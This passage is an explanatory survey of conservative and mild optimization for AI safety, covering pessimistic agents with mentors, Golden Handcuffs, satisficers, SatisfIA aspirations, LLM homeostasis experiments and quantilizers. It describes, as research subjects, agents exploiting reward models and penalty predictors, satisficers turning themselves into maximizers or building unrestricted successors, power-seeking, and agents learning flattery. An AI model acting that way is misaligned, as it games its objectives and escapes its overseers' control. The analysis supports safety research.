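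Another approach restrains the selection as a whole instead of adjusting each score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduces an algorithm of this kind and proves that its performance does not degrade as it uses more computation. Yu, Wu and Block consider it too conservative, because it penalizes all unfamiliar answers alike and so rejects some that are really better. How much caution hurts performance depends partly on the data. For a related method, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the best responses.

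### What 512 samples leave untested

The search in this experiment was weak. The winner of 512 draws lies, on average, at the 99.8th percentile of the language model's ordinary output. The model wrote every candidate without regard to the penalty, and the adjusted score only determined which one was chosen. An AI that could repeatedly revise an answer to raise its adjusted score would be searching for text that the reward model overrates and that is easy for the predictor. The predictor would then be part of the proxy objective, and the AI could exploit the predictor's errors as well as the reward model's.

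One of the paper's comparisons suggests that such errors exist. Full-size predictors reproduced the reward model's numbers more accurately than simplified ones, but selection with them was less accurate at the largest n (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). The researchers attribute this to very good predictors also doing well on unfamiliar answers and so failing to flag them. The penalty therefore relies on the predictor doing badly on unfamiliar answers.

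Few experiments optimize directly against a cautious system. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that language models with more conservative initial training exploited a reward model more during later reinforcement learning. But they compared only three levels of conservatism, and their measurements don't consistently support the mechanism they propose.

### A reward function as evidence

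A planner can also treat its goal as uncertain and use its search to avoid unfamiliar cases. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through lava because the function doesn't penalize it.

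Their robot treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she chose a function that works well *on the maps she had in mind*:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behavior on those maps),

where β expresses how good the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards. From this it infers a probability for each possible true reward function. Functions that differ only in how they value lava lead to the same behavior on a map without lava, so Alice's choice provides no evidence about which of them is correct.

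Suppose the robot considers a square of lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximized expected reward would still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead. It samples plausible reward functions, gives each square the lowest value that any of them assigns, and picks the best route under those values. Lava now counts as −10, so the robot goes around it.

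The experiment used Lavaland, a grid world in which lava covered 5% of the squares on the test maps. The robot largely avoided lava when one of its sensor readings was specific to lava. It also did well without such a reading, when it received only 50 raw numbers for each square and the stated reward was a simple function of those numbers. It had much more trouble when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets labeled each square first. The classifier had to assign lava to one of those three categories, so the robot planned with less evidence that the square was unfamiliar.

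The researchers name two further limits. A robot that avoids everything it can't evaluate will also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The method also fails if none of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the true one. For example, if the robot perceives terrain only as color values, a simple weighted sum of those values probably can't express what Alice wants.

Worst-case planning also needs a neutral point, because rewards have meaning only relative to one another. A very uncertain robot stays where it is if the designers assign zero to the starting position, and tries to reproduce its average behavior from training if they assign zero to that behavior. Using the training average worked best in Lavaland, where routes like the old ones usually remained available. Designers of a more capable agent would face the same choice in places where standing still, or carrying on as before,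 could be dangerous.

### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Their agent starts with a very large collection of world-models that predict its observations and rewards, and updates the models' probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. With β = 0.95, the agent is "95% pessimistic". It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

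An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls toward zero.

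Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. For each such event, the agent's collection includes a model that agrees with the real world until E occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. For instance, everything works as usual until somebody assembles a burrito with a nanomachine, after which no reward ever comes again. No past observation can count against this model, because it has made exactly the same predictions as the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. In symbols,

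P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial probability for the model in which E ends all reward. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. A long initial period of decisions by the mentor can help, since it raises the probability of the true model and of its pessimistic copies.

The designers don't have to know what E is, so the argument also covers a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, provided that a program could recognize it within the time and memory limits that define the agent's models. To the extent that a harm is unprecedented, this boundary is much stronger than a penalty learned from 5,000 math answers.

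But the guarantee covers only what the agent itself sets off. Another of Cohen and Hutter's results shows why this matters. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads pays 1 while tails pays ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer of these choices will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would probably never have happened with the mentor alone. Let E be the moment the observer becomes that certain. E is bound to happen, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly does not take the action that completes it, so the mentor must complete it with an ordinary flip after a long run of the agent's choices. If E were a catastrophe, a mentor who was safe when acting alone could complete it.

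### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from a simpler design in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, for some large L. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. The name refers to pay arrangements that make an employee reluctant to leave.

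Apart from this, the agent is a maximizer. It is a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. At each step t, the procedure is:

1. If a mentor is partway through a turn in control, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect from here on. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
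3. Whatever that value is, with probability t^(−1/3) the agent picks a mentor at random and hands over control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The random handovers are there so that the agent can learn from the mentors' strategies. The rule about −1 is for safety. Let p be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that every reward from now on will be −L. Since no reward exceeds 1, the agent's expected value is at most

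1 − (L + 1)p,

which falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in a mentor.

New events raise p for the same reason as in Cohen and Hutter's proof. Among the programs that the agent considers are some that reproduce everything it has observed until a certain event happens, and then give −L forever. If the event is easy to specify, the program is short and therefore carries substantial weight. Ebtekar and Cohen write K(E) for the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can recognize E. They prove that if

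L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the maximizing part of the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. A single precedent doesn't necessarily free the agent to repeat the event, either. With a larger L, the event must have occurred more times before the agent can cause it.

The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor, not counting mentors it almost never selects. Its *regret* is the value it loses compared with that mentor. For any small ε, the number of steps among the first T with regret of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ignoring constants and the ε in the exponent, that bound is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. Cohen and Hutter had shown only that their agent eventually catches up with a single mentor, and they gave no rate.

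The constants are large, though. The paper's bound on the total squared shortfall includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The squared shortfall can't exceed 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds this term. With L at 999, that takes about 2 × 10^20 steps. An actual agent might catch up far sooner, since such bounds are often loose, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Mentors also remain busy for a long time. The expected total of safety handovers has a fixed ceiling however long the agent runs, but random handovers become longer as they become rarer. With γ = 0.99, the formulas imply that mentors are in control for roughly 70% of steps around the millionth step and roughly a quarter around the billionth. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to prove their theorem. A practical system could use a different one, but it would need its own analysis.

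### How safe are the mentors?

Neither theorem prevents a catastrophe that a mentor causes. To avoid causing one, a mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognize every dangerous one, just as a cook can avoid poisoning people without knowing much toxicology. But a mentor who takes over partway through a task inherits the results of everything the agent has done so far, and a cook who takes over may not know what is already in the pot. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this problem, and the coin example shows that it can arise even when each of the agent's actions looks ordinary. The risk grows with several mentors, since any one of them can set the precedent.

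They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the new one. The safety theorem should cover this case too if no mentor has ever created another agent and a short program can recognize when one is created. It would offer less protection in a workplace where mentors routinely start other AI systems.

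### Harms that take many words to describe

Each additional bit in the description of a harm doubles the L needed to rule it out. Twenty more bits multiply L by about a million and the regret bound's L² term by about a trillion. This matters because many harms, such as poisoning, are hard to describe.

The agent may still avoid a harm that is complicated to describe if it comes with something new that is simpler to describe. Nobody has to define ricin if the agent calls a mentor whenever an ingredient has never been in the kitchen. But this protection weakens if the mentors often try new ingredients, because adding one becomes a common event that the agent can eventually carry out itself. Ruling out ricin would then require a much longer description of ricin itself. The mentors could keep the protection by never experimenting, but the kitchen would then get no new recipes.

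Since the agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, the theorem can also rule out success. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, and a short program can recognize it, a sufficiently cautious agent won't be the first to achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can formally verify that the mentors are safe.

### A learner that nobody can build

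No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it has to consider every program, including those that never finish. Cohen and Hutter's approach can be restricted to events that a program can recognize quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which like the ideal learner tend to favor simple explanations, could approximate it well enough.

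An approximation could lose the part that makes the agent safe. Both proofs depend on the agent keeping some belief in worlds that look normal until an unprecedented event and then turn terrible. No past evidence supports these worlds over the ordinary one, and representing them doesn't help a neural network predict its training data. Yu, Wu and Block's predictor is a practical substitute of a sort, but an unfamiliar answer may happen to be easy to predict. Neither theory paper includes an experiment, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only testing can show whether some value of L would make an agent safe and useful enough for real work.

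Even the ideal agent maximizes its proxy objective among actions that have a precedent. If the mentors sometimes flatter customers to get better ratings, flattery is one of those actions. The agent can learn that it works and use it more often than the mentors do, just as it came to prefer heads.

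## Does settling for "good enough" stop the search for loopholes?

An agent that maximizes within limits will press against them, so any gap in them matters. *Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal without pushing the score as high as it will go. The usual example is an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without filling the galaxy with pink cars to make sure it has succeeded or continuing to work for tiny improvements in its score.

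Mild optimization would also make flaws in other safeguards less dangerous. Suppose the AI must paint the car with few side effects. A maximizer would try to reduce the measured side effects to exactly zero, and might exploit an error in the measure to do so. A mild optimizer would accept a fairly low figure, so a small error would be less likely to matter.

The best-known form of mild optimization is satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1956. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that is good enough. The paper adds that having a target affects how animals take risks. Animals that expect to fall short of the food they need tend to choose variable sources, while those that expect to have enough tend to choose reliable ones.

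Simon used "satisficing" to describe creatures that can't examine every option. People have applied the word to at least three designs for a capable AI. One caps the utility function and maximizes the result. Another accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold. A third goes through plans in some order and takes the first that passes.

### Capping the goal

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI still has a reason to continue because it can never be completely certain that a car is pink. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one is, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. The AI could add cameras, guards and spare cars, and turning all the matter it can reach into pink cars might raise the probability slightly further. If using more energy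 always raises the probability, even slightly, the AI will use all the energy it can get. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) mentions a similar agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

A cap on utility does stop an agent from gambling on enormous but very unlikely payoffs. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares a guaranteed nine paperclips with a one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips. The gamble yields ten paperclips on average, so an ordinary maximizer takes it. If utility stops rising at nine, the gamble is worth only 9 × 10^−100, so the agent takes the nine. But the capped agent will still take extreme measures to become slightly more certain of getting them.

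### Accepting any plan above a threshold

An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car can settle for an ordinary paint job with a 0.96 chance. But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also passes, and the threshold gives the AI no reason to prefer the paint job. The AI needs another rule for choosing among the plans that pass, and its safety depends largely on that rule.

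Picking a plan at random from those that are "good enough" can be dangerous, and it comes closer to maximizing as the designers raise the threshold. In an invented example, the AI considers 900 ordinary plans, whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 extreme plans, whose chances all exceed 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, about 450 ordinary plans pass, so 18% of the passing plans are extreme. With a threshold of 0.95, only 45 ordinary plans pass and the extreme share rises to 69%. At 0.99, it is 92%.

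Taking the first plan that passes could work better if the search begins with ordinary methods, because the AI might never consider an extreme one. But the designers then have to control the order of the search. If it starts with plans that are short to describe, it might soon reach an extreme one such as "build a machine that gets cars painted". Planning also involves many smaller choices, and a programmer can as easily tell the AI to take the top-ranked option at each one as to take any good option. Taking the top-ranked option at a few of these steps can bring maximization back into an AI that satisfices only at the end.

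An agent that accepts any plan with at least nine *expected* paperclips can also accept the gamble with one chance in 10^100, although it will almost certainly end up with none. An agent required to keep its expected utility above the threshold in the future could blind itself or switch itself off once it got there, according to a reply in the same discussion. It would then receive no further information that could lower its expected utility.

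### Can a satisficer become a maximizer?

Armstrong's main argument concerns a satisficer that can rewrite itself. For a utility function U, it starts from the inequality

E[U, if an agent maximizing U exists] ≥ E[U, if an agent satisficing U exists].

A satisficer sometimes passes up the decision with the highest expected utility, which a maximizer would take. So if a satisficer has some strategy that meets its threshold, turning itself into a maximizer will generally meet the threshold too. If the strategy is complicated and the satisficer can rewrite itself easily, becoming a maximizer is also simpler. Armstrong concludes that, without extremely well-designed rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

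The inequality establishes only that a satisficer *may* become a maximizer, which is less than the title of the post suggests. Several commenters objected that an agent whose expected utility is already above the threshold has no reason to change. It has no reason to avoid the change either, and in some situations nothing else will do. One commenter described Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, who appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects

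½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only becoming a maximizer meets her threshold.

Sally wouldn't have to rewrite herself if she could commit to a complete strategy before the show. But the only strategy that passes is the one a maximizer would follow, so the result is the same. In an easier game, several strategies would pass and she could choose among them as a satisficer.

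Armstrong's inequality can fail if other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers. A commenter also suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance that could defeat it. This protection lasts only while the AI is too weak to overcome the resistance.

A rule against becoming a maximizer has its own nearest unblocked strategies. A satisficer that can't rewrite itself might build a maximizer instead, for example to gather resources, and this helper could carry on after the satisficer had enough and stopped. A helper that isn't a maximizer could also do great damage, for example a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself without choosing the best plan for anything.

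A satisficer approves of its own design, since building another satisficer is an acceptable plan, but it may not preserve that design, since building a maximizer is acceptable too. Theorists call such an agent *reflectively consistent* but not *reflectively stable*. Limiting the AI's effort would not solve this, because handing the job to a powerful optimizer may take less effort than painting the car. A quantilizer has some protection, because becoming a maximizer would narrow the range of outcomes much more than the quantilizer aims to.

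### Decision rules that keep options open

Even a satisficer that never changes its design may tend to seek power, which is roughly the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes. An agent loses that ability if someone switches it off. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied how different decision rules behave across many possible goals.

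Their simplest example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The maximizer chooses the ending worth 10. The satisficer has a threshold of 3, so it picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5.

| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximizer's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
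|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The satisficer favors surviving in two of the six assignments and is evenly balanced between surviving and dying in the other four. Averaged over all six, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, the same as an agent that ignores utility and picks an ending at random. This is because two of the three endings involve survival, and each ending gets each utility equally often. Satisficing makes the agent's choices less definite for any one goal, but here it doesn't change how often the agent survives on average.

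Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Suppose the options that require staying alive contain n copies of the options that don't, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller set into n separate parts of the larger one. For any utility function, consider all the ways of rearranging its values among the outcomes. At least n times as many rearrangements make the rule favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. The theorem covers satisficing, taking the best of k random options, and even minimizing utility.

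Under all of these rules, changing the goal can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli call such agents *retargetable*. An agent that always presses the same button is not retargetable, and a weak learning algorithm may not be either. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN can't learn to leave the first room, so rewarding it for items elsewhere won't get it to leave. An algorithm that explores well can leave, and far more outcomes lie outside the room than inside it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want to use them for many tasks.

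The theorem counts possible goals without estimating how likely developers are to choose each one, and Turner and Tadepalli say it doesn't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. A satisficer with a well-chosen goal could be harmless. The proof also doesn't cover rules that depend on something besides expected utility, such as how much a plan changes the world. Many plans may pass a satisficer's threshold, so it could use such a rule to choose among them.

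### Aiming at a target rather than above it

One reply to Armstrong proposed adding an upper limit. The agent would get a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. It would then have a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range.

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents with targets like this. In posts from April 2024, Heitzig and several co-authors call the target an *aspiration*. In the simplest case, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity, such as apples, equal a given number.

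The agent uses a model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals achievable from each state. It can meet the target if and only if the target lies within this range. A crude way to meet it would be to maximize the total with some probability and minimize it otherwise. SatisfIA illustrates the danger with an agent told to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. The agent might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the average temperature correct.

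The project's algorithm allows the agent to use more moderate actions. In outline, with e as the current target, it works as follows:

1. For each action, find the range of expected totals that the agent could still achieve after taking it, and set a target for the action within that range.
2. Choose an action whose target e⁻ is no higher than e, and another whose target e⁺ is no lower.
3. Take the second action with probability p = (e − e⁻)/(e⁺ − e⁻) and the first one otherwise, so that the average target is e. If both targets equal e, either action will do.
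4. Observe the new state. Set the next target at the same relative position in the new state's range as the chosen action's target had in its own range, and repeat.

In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent at home needs apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys either three or six apples. Suppose the target is three and the agent takes public transport. Its expected total can then range from 2 to 4, with the target at the midpoint. If the agent reaches the market in time, the range becomes 3 to 6 and the target moves to the new midpoint, 4.5, so the agent tosses a coin to choose between three and six apples. If it arrives too late, it gets none. Zero, three and six apples are therefore equally likely, and the average is three. If the agent had walked, it could have bought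 exactly three apples every time.

SatisfIA proves that the algorithm achieves the target on average if the model of the world is correct and the initial target is within range. Individual results can still vary widely, as in the apple example. SatisfIA also extends the algorithm to target intervals, which give the agent more room to choose. Ordinary satisficing is a special case in which the upper end of the interval is the highest total the agent could achieve.

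For the pink car, designers could ask for a probability of success between 0.95 and 0.97. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success would no longer meet the target by itself. But the agent could meet it by carrying out that plan with probability 0.96 and doing nothing the rest of the time. An upper limit on the overall probability of success doesn't exclude extreme plans, so the agent also needs a safe way to choose among the plans that meet its target.

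SatisfIA presents this freedom to choose as the main advantage of aspirations. Usually only one plan, or a few similar ones, maximizes a score, but very many can meet a target, so the agent can choose among them using separate safety criteria. Criteria that work are hard to find, and the simplest ones failed in another example with apples. The agent has a week to end up with fourteen apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day.

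A criterion that kept each action's target near the middle of that action's range led the agent to harvest the maximum on the first two days. A criterion that favored moderate amounts each day led it to do nothing for four days, harvest two apples on the fifth and then harvest the maximum on the last two. With the two criteria added together, the agent harvested six, four, two and one apples on the first four days, then chose randomly between one and none until it had enough or reached the last day. None of these rules avoided an extreme action, because each applied only one step ahead.

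The SatisfIA team is studying measures that look further ahead, such as how much disorder the agent could still cause and how far the final state would be from the initial one. The team acknowledges that a combined safety score might still leave something out. Minimizing that score as far as possible would then recreate the original problem, with the score as the new proxy objective. The team therefore recommends keeping some randomness in the choice, with a preference for actions that score as safer.

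The guarantees also assume a finite world and an agent whose model of it is already accurate. The project leaves open how to stop the agent from causing another agent to maximize something on its behalf. An upper limit discourages this only if the maximizer would push the total above it, so the agent could still hire a ruthless profit maximizer to supply exactly the apples it needs.

### Do language models stop at a target?

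In SatisfIA, programmers must write the agent's decision rule directly rather than leave it to a large neural network. Most current AI agents are language models, which usually receive a target as an instruction. Experiments are needed to determine whether they stop once they reach it.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues for goals that work like body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, he suggests that an agent with such goals could do a limited amount of work whenever people change the set point. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models could follow goals like these. They ran ten 100-step trials on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

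In the basic test, a model had to keep a quantity near a target. At each step it chose how much to add, and a random change then moved the quantity up or down. The model received one point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model also lost 10 points for each unit of the difference. The prompt described the rules and included the full history. Both models mostly succeeded.

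The same task with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, was much harder for both models, and they sometimes drove one quantity far above its target. In the most extreme trial shown, GPT-4o mini began adding larger and larger amounts after 30 steps, up to 325 units at a time, and finished 10,978 units above the target. Near the end, it was losing about 110,000 points per step in penalties and gaining at most 325 for the units it added. In another trial, it kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb to more than 200 units above. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a separate account of the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that models usually didn't recover after their behaviour changed in this way.

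In another test, which had no upper target, the model could add up to ten units per step to two totals, with diminishing returns for each and a penalty for imbalance between them. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into a single total from the eleventh step onward and ended with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. Telling the models to balance the totals helped, but GPT-4o mini still finished one trial with that instruction at 125 and 1,105.

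These models weren't exploiting a loophole, since they lost points by going past the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may have been copying their own recent actions or reverting to a tendency to maximize learned in training. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how common the problem is, because the paper presents selected excerpts without overall failure rates, and both models are far behind current ones.

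A target can also keep an agent going when it should stop. Shinriki and colleagues analyze a simple learner that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. It gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward − target),

and picks the option with the highest value. When an option beats the target, the learner settles on it. When every option falls short, all the values are negative, and options with few trials look better because their shortfall counts for less. For example, if two options pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average and the target is 0.9, the formula leads the learner to split its trials about 57% to 43% indefinitely. With a target of 0.55, it could settle on the better option. In the researchers' simulations, adjusting the target in light of the evidence reduced the loss.

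Language models sometimes behave similarly when they gamble. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested them on simulated slot machines and investments, and found that bankruptcies rose substantially when the models could set their own targets and choose how much to bet. Sometimes a model kept going because it hadn't reached the target it had set. In one investment test, GPT-4o mini had $70 left after a loss and decided to aim for $100. Larger bets alone can cause more bankruptcies, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the targets.

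Models can also misjudge what "good enough" means when nobody is tempting them. In *SimulCost* (2026), language models chose settings for physics simulations, where finer settings give more accurate results but take more computation. Experts who reviewed the models' reasoning found that some chose settings far finer than the task required. In other cases a model stopped as soon as the result was accurate enough, and missed a way to get it with less computation.

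Telling a model when to stop doesn't always help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept querying a source after judging its results useless. Giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, permission to answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but often at the wrong time. When the source failed three times and then recovered, on 55% of questions the model answered before receiving any real result. Only the larger Qwen3-32B relied partly on its own judgments of the results to decide when to stop. Every model did better when an outside program enforced the stopping rule. This gives some support to SatisfIA's decision to have ordinary code choose actions, although ending a useless search is much simpler than recognizing which of many acceptable plans is safe.

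## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

A *quantilizer* chooses at random among high-scoring plans. Unlike a satisficer that picks evenly, it weights each plan by how likely a trusted source would be to choose it. Jessica Taylor, lead author of the MIRI agenda that discussed conservative concepts, introduced the design in 2015. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's article, calls the design a formalization of satisficing.

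The trusted source takes the form of a *base distribution*, which assigns a probability to every available action. For example, the probability of an action could be the chance that a human given the same task would take it. The designers also choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. The procedure is:

1. Rank the actions by expected proxy score.
2. Go down the list from the top, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
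3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 0.1, the agent takes a random action from the best tenth of what a human might do. Each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If the last action included would take the total base probability past q, it gets only the probability that remains. Suppose three actions, from best to worst, have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The first gets 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, the second gets the remaining 0.5 and the third gets nothing.

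The "best tenth" is a tenth of the probability, not a tenth of the number of actions. If an AI can think of many versions of one extreme plan, a satisficer that picks evenly among all passing plans becomes more likely to do something extreme with each version it adds. A quantilizer doesn't, because the small probability that people would do anything of that kind is divided among the versions.

At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero base probability. In between, the proxy objective steers the agent toward useful results and the base distribution keeps it close to ordinary methods. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if the base distribution gives the plan a low probability,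 even when the plan scores highly on the flawed objective.

A program can run a quantilizer without an explicit description of the base distribution, as long as it can sample from it. A language model trained to imitate people could provide the samples. For q = 0.1, the designers would use some of them to estimate the score that marks the top tenth, and the agent would then keep drawing until an action reached that score. This takes 1/q draws on average, which is ten for q = 0.1 and a million for q = 0.000001. LessWrong's *Quantilization* nevertheless describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

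### The limit on hidden loss

*Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A person who takes an apple at random will very probably get a good one, without having to trust any particular apple. But a person who searches for the apple that scores highest on a flawed test may find the rotten one every time.

The quantilizer's guarantee makes this precise. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Every action gets D(a)/q, a remainder no larger than that, or nothing, so

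Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden loss of each action. The designers don't know these losses, but they assume that none is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden loss = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The last sum is the expected hidden loss of the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times that loss in expectation, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The assumption that losses are never negative is necessary because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

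The same argument limits the probability of any particular disaster. Suppose that a person told to make money on the stock market would accidentally cause a crash once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if nobody had defined a crash or thought of the possibility. For a given q, the bound depends only on how often the harm happens under the base distribution, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent offers weaker protection against harms that take many words to describe. However, the bound is never zero for a harm that people sometimes cause.

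If the expected hidden loss of the base distribution is at most k, the bound also guarantees a minimum true value:

expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why a designer might be willing to assume a small k. A good teacher who leaves something out of the stated goal has to show it in the demonstrations. For example, someone teaching a robot to clean may never mention vases but can still be careful not to break any.

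### One bad plan among a thousand

Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans. Plan i has a proxy score of i/10, so the scores run from 0.1 to 100. Plan 1,000 has a hidden loss of 1,000, and the other plans have none. A plan chosen at random has an average score of 50.05 and an expected hidden loss of 1, so its expected true value is 49.05.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from plans 901 to 1,000. Their average score is 95.05. The bad plan now has one chance in 100, which makes the expected hidden loss 10 and the expected true value 85.05. Other values of q give these results:

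| q | Number of plans in use | Average proxy score | Expected hidden loss | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 75.05 | 2 | 73.05 |
| 0.141 | 141 | 93.00 | 7.09 | 85.91 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 adds 45 points of score and only 9 of hidden loss. Reducing it again, from 0.1 to 0.01, adds just 4.5 points of score and 90 of hidden loss. In this example,

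expected true value = 100.05 − 50q − 1/q,

which is highest at q = 1/√50, or about 0.14, where it comes to about 85.9.

A moderate mistake in choosing q does little harm here, since halving or doubling the best q gives a true value of about 82.4 in both cases. Among large mistakes, choosing too small a q is much worse, because the true value can fall to −900. The worst result of too large a q is imitation, which has a true value of 49.05. Designers who are unsure should therefore choose a larger q.

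The best q depends on the hidden loss that the designers expect from the base distribution. If this is k instead of 1, the last term of the formula becomes k/q and the best q is √(k/50), so quadrupling the hidden loss doubles the best q. Once k reaches 50, the best q is 1, because no improvement in score can make up for the extra risk. If k is zero, none of the actions that people might take has a hidden loss, so the agent can safely take the one with the highest score.

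For other sets of scores, designers can compare k with

q × (average score of the selected actions − score at the cutoff).

If this quantity is greater than k, a slightly smaller q improves the guarantee, and if it is less than k, a slightly larger q does. In the example, the quantity is about 2 at q = 0.2 and about 0.5 at q = 0.1, so the best q is between 0.1 and 0.2. The rule also implies that q should be large when the scores are nearly equal, since the agent then gains little by being selective.

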